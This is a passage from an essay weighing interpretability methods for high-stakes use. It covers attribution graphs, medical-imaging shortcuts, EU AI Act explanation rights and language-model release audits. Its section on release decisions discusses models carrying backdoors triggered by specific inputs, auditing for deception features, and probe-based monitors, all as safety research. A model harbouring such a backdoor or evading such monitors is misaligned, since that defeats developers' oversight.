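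1. **Replacing the MLP blocks.** They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the blocks. For this prompt, they kept the model's own attention patterns and added error terms for whatever the transcoder got wrong. The resulting replacement model gives the same output as the original.
2. **Tracing contributions.** They calculated the effect of each active feature on later ones by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection. They then removed features and connections that contributed little to the answer.
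3. **Labelling.** They read passages of text that activate the remaining features and grouped related features by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", "capital" activates "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "say Austin".
4. **Suppressing groups.** They returned to the original model and pushed each group's activation below zero. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that weren't capitals.
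5. **Swapping groups.** They found the features for California with a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is the most convincing step because the graph predicted a specific new answer. But the graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model apparently uses both the two-step route and a direct one.

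Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are all successes.

### What the graphs leave out

Error terms make the replacement model match the original exactly, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they come from. *Circuit Tracing* describes a request for malware in scrambled spelling, which Claude refused. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. Without error terms, the replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of prompts, in a test that left out the easiest ones.

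*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match is exact only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. Suppose the analyst's parts for the small network include h1 but not h2. At (1,1), h2 is 0 and y = 2·h1, so the explanation is exact and the error term is 0. The explanation predicts that removing x2 will lower y to 0, but y falls only to 1 because h2 switches on. Intervening on the original network shows that the explanation is incomplete but doesn't identify the missing part. Even if the parts included h2, a standard attribution graph for (1,1) wouldn't show it, because these graphs include only active features.

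Graphs also don't show why the model attends to a particular word. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and a later sentence breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". *Circuit Tracing* keeps attention patterns fixed in its interventions too, so they can't reveal this gap.

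The choice of parts can change the number of steps in an explanation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while cross-layer transcoders put them all in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but hides how features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other in the longer graph. A two-step graph is therefore weak evidence that the model uses exactly two steps.

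Labelling a feature wrongly causes further errors. Claude has a feature that responds to additions in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The researchers first thought it responded to any sum ending in 5, because they had looked only at text examples. They discovered the mistake because they could test the feature on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, but no such complete test exists for a concept like refusal.

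Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that a poor decomposition undermines all later steps, because even perfectly described parts won't add up to a complete explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a laboratory animal, whose biology is a guide to another species only as far as the two are alike.

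Researchers can measure how closely the replacement matches the original model by intervening in the original. For pairs of features in the 18-layer model, the graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablation. *DifFRACT* reports median correlations of 0.57 to 0.69 for graphs of three image generators. The estimates are therefore useful for choosing experiments but too inaccurate to replace them. They are also less reliable across many layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement and the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

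### Later work on attribution graphs

Researchers have since extended the method, but it still takes a lot of human work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that process both images and text, with human experts deriving the final circuit from each graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates part of the grouping. Bushnaq and colleagues build their graphs from parts of the weights instead of transcoder features.

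Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment with plain neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups that matched the categories Lindsey and colleagues had found. Suppressing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When the "Texas" group was suppressed, the model named the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

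### When methods agree

Agreement of this kind is evidence that the groups are not an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder, because an artefact would be unlikely to reappear among the neurons of a different model. In a similar example, the features in *Circuit Tracing* suggest that Claude adds numbers by working out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately, then combining them. An earlier study of neurons also found that language models add numbers with several parallel rules of thumb, and a study of how models represent numbers found directions for size and for remainders.

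However, the Dallas result is weaker evidence than six matching groups suggest. Arora and colleagues knew the categories beforehand and chose the 23 neurons by hand. Anyone who broke the question down would also think of Dallas, Texas, capitals and Austin. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". Where that is true, the agreement is better evidence that two models work alike than that two methods confirm each other.

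Methods that share an assumption can also produce the same error. Both Dallas studies kept attention patterns fixed when they traced the circuit, so neither could show why the model attended to "Dallas".

Combining methods helps less when they share a flaw. Suppose each of two methods accepts 20 per cent of wrong explanations. If their errors are independent, both methods accept 4 per cent of wrong explanations. Now suppose half of each method's errors come from a shared flaw, which affects 10 per cent of wrong explanations, and the rest are independent. Both methods then accept about 11 per cent. Adding a third method with the same flaw lowers this only to about 10 per cent, whereas adding a third independent method would have lowered the original 4 per cent to 0.8.

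The steps of an attribution graph are even less independent, because each one uses the output of the step before. The labels describe the transcoder's features, and the interventions change those same features. The interventions still test the graph, because the original model produces the answer, which can contradict the graph.

The test is more demanding when the rest of the model can respond freely. Arora and colleagues allowed this by fixing only the chosen neurons and letting attention change. But they chose how strongly to change each group, and *Circuit Tracing* usually chose the layer where an intervention had the largest effect. Such choices make it easier to confirm a graph. A stricter test would specify the strength, the layer and the expected answer before running the model.

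## What high-stakes use demands and how far each family meets it

An attribution graph that researchers confirm too easily does little harm as long as it stays in a paper. The risk is greater when a radiologist uses a heat map to decide whether to accept a diagnosis, or when a company uses internal analysis to decide whether to release a language model. An explanation used in this way has to meet five demands:

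1. It is right for the case at hand. A statement that is correct on average can be wrong for one patient, just as removing x2 usually lowers the small network's output but raises it at (0.6, 0.5).
2. Somebody has measured how often such explanations are wrong. This takes many checks. If 100 checked explanations all turn out to be correct, the true error rate could still be 3 per cent, because a method with that rate passes 100 checks about one time in twenty.
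3. Repeating the analysis gives the same explanation, at least in the parts that affect the decision.
4. The person responsible can use it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels were active, while a policymaker needs a summary of the whole system.
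5. It is affordable at the volume needed. If each explanation took three hours of expert work, a hospital with 100,000 X-rays a year would need about 170 full-time analysts.

How strictly these demands apply depends on when people use the explanation. In an audit before release, experts have time to check an explanation and discard it if it is wrong. An explanation shown beside each decision has to be right the first time, because it usually gets no such check.

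### Chest X-ray classifiers that learned the wrong thing

In 2020 several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

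The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models did no better. The loss also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

This test revealed a fault but not its cause, so the researchers made heat maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added by hand, and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. These networks altered the lungs in medically plausible ways, but also added or removed the side markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

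Finally, the researchers intervened by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image. This shifted the predictions in the expected direction, and by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, although a patient's position in the picture has nothing to do with the disease.

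An external test alone can miss such shortcuts. The same kind of network could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from both collections. If more men than women tested positive in both places, a classifier could use sex as a clue and still pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of the disease. This is partly an inference, because they measured that half of the performance disappeared in Spain, but not how much of the remaining half depended on shortcuts that work in both collections.

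Researchers can also look for shortcuts without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one known shortcut, such as image sharpness. If one of these classifiers can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the data contain that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. But somebody has to suspect a shortcut before building a classifier for it, whereas heat maps can draw attention to one that nobody had thought of.

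### Heat maps compared with radiologists

Clinicians often see heat maps as an aid to diagnosis, so it matters whether the maps mark the right place. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, on ten findings such as collapsed lung tissue and fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and other radiologists outlined it again to measure human accuracy.

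The main measure was intersection over union (the Jaccard index), which is the area marked by both the map and the radiologist divided by the area marked by either. If each marks 100 pixels and 50 of them overlap, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. The researchers also recorded how often the map's strongest point lay inside the reference outline.

Grad-CAM, the best method, did on average 26.6 per cent worse than the radiologists on overlap and 29.4 per cent worse on the strongest point. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76.2 per cent worse. On two findings, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped with the reference better than the radiologists' outlines did.

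These figures don't measure how often the maps are wrong as explanations. The network was very good at recognising support devices such as tubes, but the strongest point of the map lay on the device only 35.7 per cent of the time. Either the map was wrong or the network recognised the devices from something else in the picture, and Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. By their measure, a map that correctly exposed a COVID-19 classifier's reliance on side markers would also have scored badly. The benchmark does show that a clinician shouldn't use these maps to locate disease.

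### Skin-lesion classifiers and altered photographs

A heat map is even less suitable for skin lesions, where properties such as colour, texture and lighting often overlap or extend over the whole picture. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) instead uses counterfactual images to audit five classifiers, two of them from consumer smartphone apps.

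Researchers trained a generative network for each classifier to produce two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. The training discouraged any change that didn't move the classifier's output in the intended direction. Two dermatologists then went through thousands of images, comparing the versions without knowing which was which and describing the differences in their own words.

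The most common difference was darker pigmentation of the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But the classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint over the whole picture. Darker surrounding skin made a "malignant" prediction more likely, most often for a classifier whose training images showed only light skin. It is unclear from the images whether the classifier responds to skin tone itself or to dim lighting, but either could harm patients with dark skin.

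The researchers could test the effect of the pink tint directly, because software can change an image's colour without altering anything else. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 photographs in one collection. Making the images pinker shifted one classifier's predictions towards benign and another's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. The researchers couldn't test most other properties this way, because no existing technique could reliably add a feature such as an irregular pigment pattern without changing something else in the image.

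This audit comes closer to meeting the fourth demand than the heat maps do, because its results are in terms doctors use. Its completeness is harder to judge because, as DeGrave and colleagues accept, dermatologists may overlook patterns that only a machine would use, and the method reveals little about features that rarely appear in the photographs. Agreement with experts is also a poor substitute for accuracy, since the classifier that agreed best with the dermatologists about which image looked malignant was not the most accurate.

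Later work at Stanford estimated how much such audits leave out. The researchers studied networks that predict patients' demographic attributes from medical images, identified the visual signals the networks might use, and measured how much performance depended on them. The signals accounted for about 42 per cent of performance on skin images and about 15 per cent on X-rays. Predicting demographic attributes is a different task from diagnosis, but the results are a reason not to treat a list of plausible signals as a full explanation.

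### Whether validation makes explanation unnecessary

The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and her colleagues argue that medicine should rely on thorough validation in many populations, not on explanations of individual predictions. One reason is that explanations can make people less careful. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk she gave in 2020, mentions an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula. In Ghassemi's own research, medical experts rated advice as less reliable if they believed it came from a machine, but the advice influenced their decisions just as much.

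Another reason is that a doctor can't check the explanation. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor sees a kidney, but the network may have responded to something else in the same place. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*).

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that hospitals don't have to choose between explanations and clinical trials. They agree that an explanation can't replace a trial. But trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors see in practice. An explanation can help developers reject an implausible model before a trial begins. Cinà and colleagues also say the objection about kidneys applies only to images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. When a model uses health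 records, an explanation can name the patient's glucose level, and a doctor can judge whether that is a sensible reason.

Ghassemi also recommends explanations for auditing models and finding bias, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. The COVID-19 study supports this use. Validation in another country exposed the fault, and heat maps and interventions identified the markers. The two sides still disagree about whether explanations help when a doctor sees them beside each prediction.

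Evidence on that question is limited. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists each judged 16 images with help from an AI. Adding explanations to that help raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, or about one more correct answer for every two dermatologists.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger effect. Three radiologists improved from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent after seeing heat maps. But they had already read the same scans without the maps, so some of the improvement may have come from reading the scans a second time.

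Reviews of the field find few tests of this kind. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that few prospective studies have examined whether explanations improve diagnosis. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found no study of kidney disease that had thoroughly validated its explanations with clinicians. Researchers have measured trust more often. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a review of ten studies. Five found that explanations increased clinicians' trust, three found no effect and two had mixed results. More trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy, so these results can't settle the argument.

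### What European law requires

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases an individual decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

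Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used in recruitment, credit assessment and education, but not those for critical infrastructure. An X-ray classifier that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device falls under Annex I, so Article 86 doesn't give patients a right to an explanation of its use. Article 13 requires providers to make all high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output.

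The dates changed in July 2026, when an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect. The main duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands, which would mean that the right to an explanation already exists. But that right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until December 2027.

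The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already has special rules for decisions made solely by automated means, and it entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in them. The right under the AI Act exists alongside this one and, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, also covers decisions in which a person takes part.

None of the three families can satisfy Article 86 alone. An account of the system's role has to describe how the organisation used the output, for instance whether an employee could overrule it, and analysing the network can't reveal that. Attribution scores or counterfactual explanations are better suited to explaining the main elements of the decision. A class visualisation would show what an ideal applicant looks like, but not why a particular applicant was rejected.

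Attribution also leaves the organisation a choice that the wording of Article 86 doesn't restrict. Take the bank that uses the small network and refuses the applicant at (0.6, 0.5), where y = 0.2. With (0,0) as the baseline, the two standard methods give:

| Method | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Both rows add up to 0.2. The bank would tell the applicant that x2 counted against the application if it used Shapley values, but slightly in favour if it used integrated gradients. Each statement follows correctly from a recognised method, and an applicant given one has no way of knowing that the other exists.

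A counterfactual explanation is easier to check, since anyone who can run the network can enter the changed values and see whether the decision changes. It also works when the bank has bought the system from another company and can't see its weights, whereas relevance propagation, integrated gradients and sparse autoencoders all require access to the network's internals. But this applicant could succeed either by raising x2 or by lowering it, so a fair explanation would have to mention both.

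### Release decisions for language models

A company about to release a language model, by contrast, has to judge how the model will behave in situations nobody has tested. Orgad and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can't settle this, because a model may contain a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Tests that don't include the trigger won't reveal the backdoor. They conclude that nobody can fully establish a model's goals without looking inside it.

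Developers have begun to examine the internals of their models. In 2025, Anthropic analysed internal activations during a safety audit of its model Claude. Orgad and colleagues cite this as a case where interpretability research led to a specific action with demonstrated use, but they consider such cases a small part of the field. Reviewers at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability flagged more than a fifth of submissions as not actionable enough.

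High-stakes use needs internal analysis, but current methods may not be able to provide it. The need is easier to meet when an audit finds a problem. If an auditor suppresses a feature that seems to represent deception and the model's behaviour changes, the company has good reason to investigate further, even without a complete explanation.

Failing to find a harmful mechanism is much weaker evidence than finding one, and it does not show that none exists. A dictionary may lack the relevant feature or fail to reconstruct the part of the activations that contains it. An attribution graph may fail on the prompts that matter for safety, as with the scrambled request for malware.

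Monitoring a model after its release is a narrower task. Linear probes did better at it than sparse autoencoders, and Google DeepMind changed its priorities. That decision fits the five demands. A monitor has to check every prompt, so even a small difference in error rate matters. If 100 prompts in a million are harmful, a monitor that catches them all but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others raises about 10,000 false alarms. The probe also needs less computation, since it calculates one weighted sum of the activations, while the encoder of an autoencoder with 131,000 entries calculates 131,000.

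DeepMind's result doesn't rule out autoencoders for audits, where the auditor may not know what to look for. The company later released its Gemma 3 suite despite the result. The same caution applies to changing a model's behaviour. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark, AxBench, in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than methods based on their internals.

Outside auditors face a further obstacle because most internal methods require the weights, which companies usually keep secret for their most powerful models. The auditors then depend on the developer for access or for the analysis itself, and can't check whether the analysis is stable when somebody else repeats it.

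### Models that people can read directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects explaining black-box models as an approach to high-stakes decisions. She wants people to use models that are interpretable by design, such as short lists of rules or scoring systems whose points a person can add up by hand. She argues that an explanation that always agreed with a black box could replace it. If it doesn't always agree, it is sometimes wrong, and the user can't tell when.

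Such a model meets several of the demands automatically. Its explanation is the calculation that produced the decision, so it is accurate in every case and takes no extra work to produce. If one of its rules gave weight to a hospital's side markers, anyone reading the model could see it.

Cinà and colleagues argue that simple models aren't always less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. They cite a model for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as the scoring systems doctors already use. They recommend using a simple model whenever possible, and deciding case by case when it would be less accurate.

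Cinà and colleagues compare black boxes to X-ray machines, because hospitals let only trained specialists operate those machines, and the specialists know enough about them to recognise a failure. They prefer this to the comparison that defenders of black boxes make with drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how the drugs work.

A less accurate model can lead to fewer mistakes if people notice its errors. Suppose a black box is right for 95 per cent of 10,000 patients and a readable model for 93 per cent. The black box makes 500 errors and the readable model 700. If doctors catch 40 per cent of the readable model's errors and none of the black box's, the readable model leaves 420 errors and the black box 500. But in the experiment that Ghassemi cites, people caught fewer errors when they could see the model's formula.

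The more serious limit is the kind of data. The stroke model's rules are readable because each entry in a medical record has a meaning. A rule about the brightness of pixel 4,017 would be no easier to understand than a neural network. Concept bottleneck models are a compromise for images. The network first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as "irregular border", and then bases its decision on these. A doctor can read and correct the concepts, but the step from pixels to concepts is still a neural network, as hard to explain as any other. People also have to choose the concepts in advance, and the dermatologists in the skin-lesion audit found influences, such as a pink tint, that nobody would have put on the list.

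Rudin's proposal is therefore strongest for decisions based on tables of meaningful data, including many of the credit and recruitment decisions Article 86 covers. It offers much less for X-rays, and so far it cannot replace a general-purpose language model.

### The demands compared with the results

The table compares the three families on the five demands, with one or two results for each. Some of these results come from research on small networks or narrow tasks.

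| Demand | Feature visualisation | Decomposition | Causal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the case at hand | Not met: it shows what a unit or class responds to in general, and the pathology study warns against reading its images as decision mechanisms | Partly met: concept maps helped people detect a border's influence in 89.1% of cases, but integrated gradients only in 53.7% | Met for the change tested: swapping side markers shifted COVID-19 predictions as expected |
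| Known error rate | Measured in experiments: with optimised images, people chose the wrong copy of a photograph 33% of the time, against 40% without help | Rarely measured: the radiology benchmark compared maps with doctors' outlines, not with what the network used | Guaranteed for certified circuits, but only in networks with up to about 10,000 parameters or a few dozen filters |
| Stable on repetition | Weak: four pathologists reached a kappa of 0.31 on class visualisations | Mixed: integrated gradients repeats exactly with the same baseline, but dictionaries from two seeds shared 30% of their features in Llama 3 8B | Mixed: a single intervention repeats exactly, but circuits from resampled prompts overlapped by 0.561 on average |
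| Usable by the person responsible | Weak: optimised images helped people predict a unit's response no more than photographs did | Mixed: explanations added 2.8 points to dermatologists' accuracy, but heat maps located disease worse than radiologists did | Good in one audit: dermatologists could describe the differences between counterfactual images in medical terms |
| Affordable at the volume needed | Yes for a few classes: 8,192 optimisation steps per image, with no need to repeat them for each patient | Yes for heat maps, at 204 per second with relevance propagation; no for attribution graphs, which take hours of work each | Yes for one changed input, which takes one extra run; no for every edge of GPT-2 small, which takes 6.4 million runs for 100 prompts |
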